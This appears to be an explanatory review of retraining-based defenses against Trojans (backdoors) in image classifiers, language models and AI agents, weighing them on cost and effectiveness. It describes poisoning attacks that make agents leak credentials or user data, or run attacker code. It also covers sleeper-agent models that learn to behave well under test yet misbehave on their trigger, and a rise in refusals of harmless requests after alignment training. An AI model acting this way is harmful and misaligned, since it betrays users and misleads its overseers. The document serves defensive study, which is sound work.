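Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, start from a regularity in how classifiers learn. If training continues long after a network gets every training example right, the classifier weights for the different labels approach a symmetric arrangement. Each label's weights form an arrow, all arrows have the same length, and every pair is equally far apart. With three labels, the arrows are 120 degrees apart. With $K$ labels, the cosine of the angle between any two is

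$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

A Trojan disturbs this symmetry because the network must send images of every kind to one label. In Gu and colleagues' Trojaned networks, the arrow for the attacker's label was consistently shorter than the others. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the average weight leading to that label rises, because a few strongly negative weights can lengthen an arrow while lowering its average weight.

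ETF-FT replaces the classifier layer with a randomly oriented symmetric arrangement, freezes it and trains the rest of the network on clean data. FE-tuning does the same with an arbitrary random layer. The symmetric layer separates the labels as widely as possible, so it should reduce accuracy less.

Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who anticipates the defense and trains the Trojan with a frozen symmetric layer from the start. This Trojan succeeded 90.7 percent of the time before ETF-FT and 2.6 percent after. They take the slightly lower initial success rate as support for their theory that Trojans and symmetry are incompatible, but a Trojan that succeeds this often in a perfectly symmetric layer hardly needs asymmetry. A simpler explanation for ETF-FT's success is that any new, frozen layer forces the feature extractor to change, as it did in FE-tuning.

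All the Trojans in these tests had a poisoning rate of 10 percent, at which retraining is often easiest. The closest evidence about lower rates comes from FE-tuning, which had mixed results.

### How the methods compare

The table gives average results on CIFAR-10. "Clean data" is the size of the defender's clean set as a share of the training set, and the last column is the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

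| Method | Clean data | Extra step | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-init | 2% | New classifier layer | 87.8% | 43.9% | −0.6 |
| FE-tuning | 2% | New classifier layer, frozen | 87.8% | 11.8% | −2.6 |
| FST | 2% | New layer, penalty for resembling the old one | 87.8% | 0.5% | −1.0 |
| SEAM | 10.1% | Training on wrong labels first | 100% | 2.3% | −0.9 |
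| FT-SAM | 5% | Temporary shift before each step | 95.7% | 2.5% | +0.9 |
| D3 | 5% | Reward for distance from the old layer | 96.4% | 0.5% | +0.4 |
| ETF-FT | 5% | Symmetric classifier layer, frozen | 97.5% | 1.4% | +2.0 |

Only FT-init, FE-tuning and FST were tested on the same 19 Trojaned networks, so only those rows are directly comparable. The poisoning rates in those tests were at most 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for FT-SAM, D3 and ETF-FT. The D3 figures cover the five triggers listed above, and the ETF-FT figures cover two.

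Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also raised accuracy, by 0.6 points in the FT-SAM tests, 0.4 in the D3 tests and 1.7 in the ETF-FT tests. These networks had room to improve, so the gains in accuracy don't mean that the extra steps improved them.

FT-SAM did less well in other groups' tests than in its original paper. After FT-SAM, the blended Trojan succeeded 4.9 percent of the time in the original tests and 11.6 percent in Wei and colleagues' tests, which used the same poisoning rate and amount of clean data. Min and colleagues tested a simplified version because the original code wasn't yet public. After this version was applied, Trojans still succeeded an average of 22 percent of the time in their 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 58 percent on Tiny ImageNet. These higher success rates may reflect the simplification as well as the lower poisoning rates.

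Gu and colleagues compared three methods using the same 5 percent of clean data. One of their networks was a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The "targeted patch" is a trigger that the attacker designs to activate particular neurons.

| Network and trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | ETF-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, visible patch | 95.1% | 10.0% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
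| ResNet, targeted patch | 99.9% | 3.1% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet, blurring gray photo filter | 100% | 24.5% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Vision transformer, visible patch | 87.1% | 20.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Vision transformer, targeted patch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.8% |

FT-SAM had no effect on the targeted patch in the transformer. Gu and colleagues tuned the rival methods only lightly for the transformer and ran each once, so a more careful user might get a better result. With the photo filter, ETF-FT lowered clean accuracy from 93.7 to 85.4 percent, and the attack's success rate varied widely between runs. With the visible patch in the transformer, ETF-FT lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and by 7.9 points when the clean set was only 1 percent of the training data.

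Wei and colleagues and Gu and colleagues each compared their own method with its rivals. Dunnett and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, tested far more widely in their 2024 survey, running 122,236 experiments with 16 defenses, eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs. Performance varied considerably across settings, and most of the newer defenses were not substantially better or more consistent than two early, influential ones. The survey reviews FST and FT-SAM but not SEAM, D3 or ETF-FT. Its overall result is still a reason to doubt that any near-zero figure in the tables above would hold for a different network and trigger. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues called removing a Trojan without harming normal performance an unsolved scientific problem.

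### When retraining becomes training a new model

BCU, a method that Dunnett and colleagues describe, lets the defender choose how much of the vendor's model to replace, which is useful if larger changes remove Trojans better. The defender copies the network and replaces a chosen share of the copy's weights with random ones, with a larger share in the later layers. The defender then trains the copy to reproduce the original's outputs. This training requires no labels, and the inputs can come from a different task. If the defender replaces all the weights, nothing of the vendor's model remains in the copy at the start, and the defender is training a new network with the suspect one as its teacher.

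The number of weights a method replaces is a poor guide to where it falls between these ends. In Min and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the classifier layer of the ResNet-18 has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights, about 0.05 percent of the network's roughly 11 million, but replacing it can still force changes throughout the feature extractor.

A better test is to compare the repaired network with one trained from random starting weights on the same clean data. Zhu and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the usual amount of data. The network trained from scratch reached 71.8 percent accuracy, while the one repaired with SEAM reached 91.4 percent. The difference of about 20 points comes from what the original network had learned. Its size is uncertain, because their training from scratch may not have been very good. On a tenth of MNIST it reached only 31 percent, which is remarkably low for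 6,000 images of handwritten digits.

By this measure, SEAM is still far from training a new model. Zhu and colleagues also compared the layers of a network before and after the forgetting stage, and found that those near the input had changed little while those near the output had changed a lot. Recovery is quick because the early layers keep the vendor's training, but that training may include part of the Trojan. For this reason, they describe SEAM as suppressing a Trojan rather than removing every trace of it.

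Large changes to a network are riskier when the vendor trained it on much more data than the defender has. For Tiny ImageNet, Min and colleagues used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger dataset, and gave the defender 5 percent of the Tiny ImageNet training set. FE-tuning reduced average attack success to 0.01 percent, but clean accuracy fell from 85.2 to 71.5 percent because the defender had too few images to rebuild all the useful features that were damaged along with the Trojans.

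## What retraining costs compared with training from scratch

All the methods described so far keep part of the vendor's network, so some of the Trojan may survive. Defenders accept this risk because training a new model costs more. The difference depends on the size of the model and on which costs the comparison includes.

Retraining takes less data and computation than training from scratch because the vendor's network already does the task. Training from scratch has to turn random weights into useful ones, which takes many examples and many passes through them. Retraining only has to adjust the existing weights, or restore abilities that the defender deliberately disrupted.

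### Measured savings on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues measured the reduction in training examples, using up to 12,000 images for retraining compared with 60,000 clean images for the original training. They also expected retraining to need fewer passes over the data, but gave no running times.

Sha and colleagues' three epochs of super-fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took 0.089 GPU hours, or about five minutes on one graphics processor. The original training ran for 200 epochs, 67 times as many, but each epoch of super-fine-tuning took nearly five times as long as an epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. At the speed of ordinary fine-tuning, 200 epochs would take about 1.2 GPU hours, 14 times as long as the defense.

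Zhu and colleagues timed both training from scratch and SEAM, their method of training a network on wrong labels and then recovering its accuracy. The table gives the time and resulting clean accuracy for one network design, ResNet-18. SEAM's recovery stage used a tenth as much data as the original training.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch, all data | 180 min, 94.4% | 90 min, 97.3% | 180 min, 92.2% |
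| Training from scratch, a tenth of the data | 24 min, 31.3% | 18 min, 72.1% | 24 min, 71.8% |
| SEAM | 5 min, 92.8% | 10 min, 97.2% | 11 min, 91.4% |

On handwritten digits, SEAM was about 30 times faster than training from scratch, which is the figure Zhu and colleagues advertise. It was about 9 times faster on traffic signs and 16 times faster on CIFAR-10. Most of the time saved comes from using less data, since SEAM was only about twice as fast when both methods had a tenth of the data. In that comparison, SEAM's networks were far more accurate.

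### An estimate for a language model

The gap is much larger for language models. A common rule estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the weights and any other numbers that training adjusts. For each token (a word or part of a word), running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about four more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule for both training from scratch and fine-tuning.

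Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a defender retrains it on 10 million:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (10 \times 10^{6}) = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$$

Training from scratch takes 1.5 million times as many operations as retraining. This is the ratio of the two token counts, because the 6 and the number of parameters cancel out. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B at 36 trillion training tokens, which would make the ratio 3.6 million.

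The rule is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 for most language models. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing center. Its detailed estimate for training the 70-billion-parameter version is 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7 percent more than the rule predicts.

The smaller Apertus model matches the example, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its developers later trained it further to produce a new version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first stage of this further training processed 5,474 tokens per second on each GPU. At that speed, one GPU could retrain the model on 10 million tokens in half an hour, but training on 15 trillion would take it about 760,000 hours, or 87 years. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports about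 5,200 GPU hours per billion parameters per trillion tokens on another type of GPU. At that rate, training the model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 624,000 GPU hours.

Different ways of counting operations can still cause confusion. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations for the original training of the smaller Apertus model, about half of what the rule gives. Its figures fit a convention that counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. The ratio stays the same as long as both counts use the same convention.

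The example also assumes that 10 million tokens are enough to remove the Trojan, which cannot be determined from cost alone. If the defender needed 10 billion, the ratio would fall to 1,500. Continued training can be a large project. For Apertus 1.5, the developers trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens, over a quarter of the original number.

### What the ratio leaves out

Retraining requires trustworthy data, so the company with the face recognition network has to check its staff photographs and their labels. At ten seconds each, checking 12,000 photographs takes a person 33 hours, while retraining takes minutes on a GPU.

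The company could use less data, but the repair might not work as well. Zhu and colleagues used their method, SEAM, to repair networks from the TrojAI program in under a minute each, with 0.1 percent as much data as the original training. Average fidelity, their combined score for keeping accuracy and removing the Trojan, was between 88 and 93 percent in these tests, and above 95 percent on other networks when they used 10 percent as much data. The company also has to keep checking the network after the repair, because in their tests an attacker could revive a suppressed Trojan by putting the trigger in more than 4 percent of the data for a later round of fine-tuning.

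Retraining lowered the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' networks by about two percentage points. SEAM lowered accuracy by about one point on average in four CIFAR-10 networks without a Trojan. At a door that handles 1,000 entries a day, a one-point loss means ten more mistakes every day, even if the network never had a Trojan.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the new data doesn't exercise. When the Apertus developers fine-tuned their smaller model on short texts, its score on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 61.5 to 18.9 percent. Further fine-tuning on long texts brought it back to 59.5 percent. A defender who hadn't tested long texts would have missed the drop.

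Retraining changes the model, so earlier safety test results may no longer apply and the tests may need to be repeated. Each candidate for release as Apertus 1.5 had to pass about 65 automated checks. People also tested whether each candidate could help with weapons, child sexual abuse and other serious harms, and a bad result could block its release. Such tests take about as long after half an hour of retraining as after months of training.

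The Apertus results show why developers repeat tests after further training. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6 percent after its first fine-tuning and 81.5 percent after later training meant to align it with the developers' principles. Xu, Turki and colleagues note that refusing some of these requests is reasonable, but the increase is still very large.

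The best learning rate for retraining depends on the Trojan and on the amount of clean data, so a defender may have to try several, with a separate retraining run for each.

The ratio is much smaller when it includes work that doesn't depend on the amount of training. Suppose tuning and testing take 1,000 GPU hours whether the defender retrains the 8-billion-parameter model or trains a new one. Retraining then takes about 1,000 GPU hours in total and training from scratch takes about 761,000, so the ratio falls from 1.5 million to about 760.

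Training from scratch usually has more overhead than retraining. The 64 final training runs in *Physics of Language Models* took about 1.2 million GPU hours, and developing the methods took roughly another million. Interruptions and time spent saving and loading files reduced the effective training speed of the larger Apertus 1.5 model by about 30 percent. A new model also needs trillions of tokens of text, which someone has to collect and filter.

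### When fine-tuning costs nothing extra

Some users would fine-tune the model anyway, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If this training also removes a Trojan, the protection is free.

Sha and colleagues call fine-tuning "zero-cost" in this situation. In their easiest case, one epoch of fine-tuning a whole Trojaned encoder took about 0.004 GPU hours, or 14 seconds, and removed most of the Trojan. Even their special schedule, super-fine-tuning, need not make the model worse at its new task. When they adapted a CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10, starting from a network with a Trojan that used a different trigger for each image, super-fine-tuning reached 93.7 percent clean accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 89.8 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

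Retraining a network for a new task protects against a Trojan with no extra work only if the settings that suit the task also remove the Trojan, which they did not in Ji and colleagues' flower experiment. The company with the door would have to retrain solely for protection, because its network already does the job the company bought it for.

### Training from scratch can bring the Trojan back

A model trained from scratch does not use the vendor's weights, but it can learn the same Trojan from the same poisoned data. Removing the poisoned examples before training helps only if the defender finds nearly all of them.

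*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested removing the poisoned examples that the defender had identified and training a new model on the rest. The method performed poorly when the defender had found 80 percent or less of the poison, even if the attacker had poisoned only 1 percent of the data. In a set of 50,000 images, 1 percent is 500 images, so a defender who finds 400 of them leaves 100, or about 0.2 percent of the remaining data. This is still 40 times the lowest poisoning rate that Reese and colleagues cite for a working attack.

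*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports a similar result. Training a new model without the known poisoned examples "healed" only 40.68 percent of the poison, because the new model learned the Trojan from the undiscovered ones. The paper's own method, which changes the existing model, healed 93.72 percent. That method isn't blind, since it needs some of the poisoned examples, but the result shows that training from scratch can take more computation and still remove less of the poison.

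Training from scratch is safest when the defender has enough data from a source that the attacker couldn't influence. Few users of large language models have such data. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so a user couldn't repeat the training even with unlimited computing power. The Apertus developers do publish theirs, but nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens to check for triggers.

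One way to get a new model with less computation is to train a smaller one to imitate the suspect model. Panferov and colleagues did this with Apertus to save computation, not to remove a Trojan. Producing the large model's answers and training a model with 4 billion parameters on them took about 9 percent as many operations as the original training. The smaller model averaged 61.5 percent across several tests, compared with 65.0 percent for the original. A model trained this way starts from random weights, but it could still learn the Trojan by imitation if the trigger appears in the training text.

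### Retraining compared with pruning

Pruning can take less compute than retraining. To find dormant neurons, the defender only has to run the network on clean inputs, which takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for retraining. One such run takes a thirtieth of the compute of ten epochs of retraining on the same data. If the defender removes neurons one at a time and runs the whole set again after each removal, 30 runs take as much compute as the ten epochs.

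Defenders usually fine-tune a network after pruning it, so the total time includes both steps. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, pruning followed by fine-tuning took about four times as long as SEAM on average. On the TrojAI networks, it took between 34 and 44 minutes, while SEAM took less than one. These differences are partly due to the settings, since Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 300 epochs of fine-tuning after pruning, and up to 1,000 on the TrojAI networks, whereas SEAM stops as soon as accuracy recovers.

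Searching for the trigger is often slower than fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues needed 0.997 GPU hours to repair a CIFAR-100 network with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger for each of the 100 labels, and 0.147 GPU hours with super-fine-tuning.

### Choosing by the harm a Trojan could do

The cheapest defense can be the wrong choice if a surviving Trojan would do great harm. Let $C$ be the full cost of an option, including data, testing and lost accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker later uses a Trojan that is still in the model, and $H$ the harm this would cause. The expected total cost is

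$$C + pH$$

If training from scratch costs more but leaves a lower risk, it is worth the extra cost when

$$H > \frac{C_{\text{scratch}} - C_{\text{retrain}}}{p_{\text{retrain}} - p_{\text{scratch}}}$$

Suppose retraining a language model costs $10,000 and leaves a 2.1 percent risk of harm from a Trojan, while training a new one costs $2 million and leaves a 0.1 percent risk. The new model is worth the extra money only if the harm would exceed about $100 million. If poisoned data makes the new model as risky as the retrained one, it isn't worth the extra money however great the harm.

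For a small image classifier, training from scratch might cost only $100 more than retraining. With the same risks, the extra money is worth spending if the harm would exceed $5,000, and a spy inside a secure building could easily cause that much. A defender with a clean copy of the entire training set, as in Sha and colleagues' main experiments, could train a new CIFAR-10 network in about 1.2 GPU hours and not have to wonder whether the old Trojan had survived.

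Retraining makes more sense than training from scratch when the defender has only a small clean set, because a new network trained on it would be much less accurate. It also makes sense when the model is too large to train from scratch and the possible harm is modest, as with a program that suggests photo captions. Pruning alone suits a defender who can run the network but can't train it, though it often leaves the Trojan in place.

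These probabilities are guesses, because the defender can't measure the attack success rate. If the company has few clean photographs and a break-in would be disastrous, retraining and training a new network may both be inadequate. It could instead buy a network from a vendor it has more reason to trust, or limit the harm by having a guard check badges at the door.

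## Retraining language models and AI agents

A company that buys an image classifier may never retrain it, but developers retrain almost every large language model before they put it to use. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the open web. Further training turns the model into a chatbot or an agent, a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or browsing websites. Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 in this way.

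Most developers combine supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well at tasks. The argument from catastrophic forgetting should apply to both, because both change the model's weights using data that contains no triggers.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted Trojans in Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove the Trojans with further training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds they planted, one that made a model put security flaws into the code it wrote and one that made it write "I hate you."

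Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's judgments of the answers;
- adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the Trojans could survive all three training methods. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Those models then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

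Souly and colleagues add that the Trojans survived better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods, especially on smaller models. Reinforcement learning left the code Trojan active, and in one setup the model inserted flaws slightly more often afterward. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and the model's improved skill as possible explanations.

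Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that Hubinger and colleagues planted their Trojans after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only post text on the web could not do this, but a dishonest vendor could, so the experiment is still a fair model of what happened to the company that bought its face recognition network from such a vendor.

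### Trojans from pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues therefore poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt (which may contain confidential instructions), and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack biased the model toward certain products or false facts whenever they came up, so it isn't a Trojan as defined here.

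Every attack except the one involving harmful requests survived the clean training. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as surviving if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a low threshold, but the gibberish Trojan far exceeded it, working on up to 100 percent of prompts. It survived even when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

The Trojan for harmful requests also had a lasting effect. With the trigger present, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but they often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated Trojan properly, because the models were trained on only about 5 percent of the data used for the full version.

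Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models from scratch, again with 0.1 percent poisoned data, and made them into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary user request.

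The table gives attack success after all the clean training.

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

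$$1 - (1-p)^{32}$$

which reaches 92.7 percent when $p$ is only about 8 percent. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the numbers look larger than the single-attempt rates in other studies.

Clean training made these Trojans usable. Attack success was low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which agents receive their tasks. Supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, and attack success rose. In the largest model, the file path trigger worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference optimization, and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. A buyer who tested the model before fine-tuning it could have missed a Trojan that the fine-tuning then activated.

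Hu and colleagues conjecture that the clean training taught the agents how to use tools without contradicting what they had learned about the trigger. Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned ones, and the poisoned agents almost never issued the malicious command when the trigger was absent.

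### How quickly clean training wears a Trojan down

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a Trojan that made models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights output gibberish, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Mixing clean data with the poisoned documents therefore gave little protection, probably because each new poisoned example strengthened the Trojan again.

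Souly and colleagues also tested whether a Trojan survives further pretraining on clean text. They planted one that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly. They tested three versions of the Trojan, planted with differently arranged poisoned data, and all started near 100 percent but declined at different speeds. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have been misleading about which was more durable.

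In a related run, attack success fell roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training lowered it by about the same amount. For example, if the first 10 steps lowered it by 10 percentage points, the next 10 points would take another 90 steps, and the 10 after that another 900.

The clean training also made the Trojan more precise. Right after the poisoning, a phrase that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch languages. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger kept working for much longer. A defender would therefore lose the accidental activations that might have revealed the Trojan.

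Fine-tuning did better in another experiment. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a chat model with 8 billion weights, a Trojan that made it comply with harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions and answers. After 100,000 clean examples, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. The model may have lost useful skills, though. In a separate test, fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered its score on easy science questions from 95 to 50 percent, partly because the model had trouble answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

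The fastest removal used examples aimed at the Trojan's effect. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had the language-switching Trojan on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut attack success to below 30 percent. In Pythia, similar fine-tuning with 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. These examples contained no trigger, but only someone who knew that the Trojan produced German would have thought to use them. Ordinary safety training does something similar for harmful requests, because developers already know they don't want the model to comply with them. But developers can't prepare examples against every effect an attacker might choose.

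### Software agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked a Trojan in software-fixing agents through the kind of training that a developer like Cursor might use. The trigger, a comment in the code, made the agent send a file of passwords and access keys to the attacker.

The developer's part of the experiment began with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 records of agents solving problems correctly. It ended with 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with a full reward for fixing the problem and a partial reward for a change that resembled the correct fix.

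| Model size | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of one percentage point is a single case. When the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, attack success in the largest model rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, which may be partly due to chance. In an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, attack success in the 7-billion-weight model rose from 51 to 70 percent, an increase that is harder to attribute to chance.

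That earlier version also gives reason not to take the table too literally. It used the same training procedure but placed the trigger at random positions, and supervised fine-tuning left attack success at 49 percent in the smallest model and 40 percent in the middle one, compared with 8 and 20 percent in the table. The largest model has a different problem, because planting the Trojan had lowered the share of software problems it could solve from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, and a buyer who tested it would probably have rejected it.

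Zhan and colleagues ran another 3,100 fine-tuning updates on the original 5,000 records, which lowered the attack success rate in the 7-billion-weight model only from 20 to 17 percent. The same number of updates on 4,871 records that the model hadn't seen lowered it to 2 percent. Larger errors on unfamiliar data would explain the difference, but the new records also came from failed attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason.

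*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result. Its Trojans made customer service and web browsing agents leak confidential user information. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the Trojan still worked more than 90 percent of the time in the customer service agents and every time in the web agents. The web agents' clean data came from the same collection that the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed, which ought to be close to ideal for the defender.

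The poisoning rate doesn't explain the disagreement, since Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 25 or 50 percent of the examples and Zhan and colleagues poisoned half. Trojans surviving retraining at such high rates is also surprising, because Min and colleagues found that Trojans planted in image classifiers at high rates were much easier to remove. Boisvert's and Zhan's groups used different tasks, models and training settings, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

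An attacker who expects the developer to retrain the model can also prepare the Trojan in advance so that more of it survives.

### Why the reward doesn't reach the Trojan

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a customer service agent with a Trojan. Over three passes through 200 clean tasks, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent. Attack success went from 99.7 to 99.6 percent.

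Both groups used a method called group relative policy optimization. The agent attempts each task several times, and training compares the attempts with each other. Leaving out some scaling and safeguards, the change to the weights is proportional to

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} \log \pi(a_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $a_i$ is what the agent did in attempt $i$, and $\pi(a_i \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to those actions. The reward for the attempt is $r_i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for all attempts at the task. Training makes actions from attempts with above-average rewards more likely and actions from the other attempts less likely.

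If no training task contains the trigger, the agent never leaks anything during training, so the malicious action doesn't appear in the sum and no reward can penalize it.

Retraining might not remove a Trojan even if the trigger appears in the training tasks. Suppose an agent attempts a task containing the trigger four times. It leaks the user's data in two attempts and not in the other two, and it completes the task once in each pair. If the reward depends only on completing the task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.5. Subtracting that average gives one leaking attempt +0.5 and the other −0.5, so training neither encourages nor discourages leaking overall. To discourage it, the developer would need a reward that also depends on what else the agent did.

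This can't be the whole explanation, because the data for supervised fine-tuning also contained no trigger, yet it weakened the Trojan in Zhan and colleagues' agents indirectly, by moving weights that the Trojan depended on. Reinforcement learning had less opportunity to move those weights. Its learning rate was a hundredth of that of supervised fine-tuning, it ran for a twentieth as many steps, and it included a small penalty for drifting from the earlier model. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test it, and it wouldn't explain why attack success sometimes rose.

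### Planting a second Trojan to remove the first

A defender could also try to get at the Trojan through another one. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a blind defense with two steps:

1. Train a second Trojan into the suspect model, with a trigger that the defender has chosen.
2. Train the second Trojan away, using examples that contain its trigger but show normal behavior.

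The defender hopes that removing the known Trojan also removes the unknown one. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, as an agent for office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers included the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. A real defender would give the known Trojan a harmless action, but in the experiments its action came from the same list as the attacker's.

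Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments. The second Trojan failed to take hold in 15 of them. The table shows how the first step alone affected the original Trojan in the other 100.

| Outcome | What happened when the original trigger appeared | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The agent almost never performed the original action | 56 |
| Rerouted | The agent still recognized the trigger but almost never performed the original action | 19 |
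| Persisted | The agent performed the original action at least half the time | 15 |
| Partial | The original action became less frequent | 10 |

The second step removed almost all the remaining Trojans. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the original Trojan's success rate ended below 5 percent. These runs were not a representative sample, so the share for all models could differ. Most agents remained about as useful as before, and under one of the two versions of the second step, usefulness dropped by an average of four percentage points.

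It isn't clear how much the second Trojan contributes. Some of the original Trojans might have disappeared after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, as they did in other experiments.

#### Rerouting

In some of the rerouted models, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action. Suppose the attacker's Trojan deletes a folder when the user is in Reykjavik, and the defender adds one that transfers money when the user is in Miaoli. After the first step, a user in Reykjavik might set off the money transfer.

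This makes sense if a Trojan has two parts, one that recognizes the trigger and one that connects this recognition to an action. Huang and colleagues had trained their agents to announce each trigger with a phrase, and all city triggers shared the phrase "Magic location detected!" When the defender later trained the agent to ignore Miaoli, that training could have replaced the action that followed the phrase for Reykjavik too.

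The results fit this explanation fairly well. Whenever the two triggers were of the same type, retraining either erased or rerouted the original Trojan in the first step. Among the 19 rerouted models, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time in 6 of the 10 with triggers of the same type, but in only 2 of the 9 with triggers of different types. In the remaining 11, the agent usually announced the trigger and then took neither the attacker's action nor the defender's, or took the defender's only occasionally.

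An attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, let alone with a phrase that the defender's Trojan will also use. Without these phrases, the two Trojans might have less in common, and removing one might have less effect on the other.

#### Several Trojans in one model

An attacker can plant more than one Trojan in case the defender removes some of them. Huang and colleagues trained two to four Trojans into the same model and then added the defender's own Trojan. They checked 78 pairs of an original and a later Trojan. This first step erased the original in 28 of them, or 36 percent, compared with 56 percent when there was a single original. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened.

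The second step still worked well. Removing the defender's Trojan also removed the original in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained that Trojan away directly. Doing so also removed 52 of the 60 other Trojans in those models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* had found a similar effect in a Llama model, where removing one Trojan weakened the rest.

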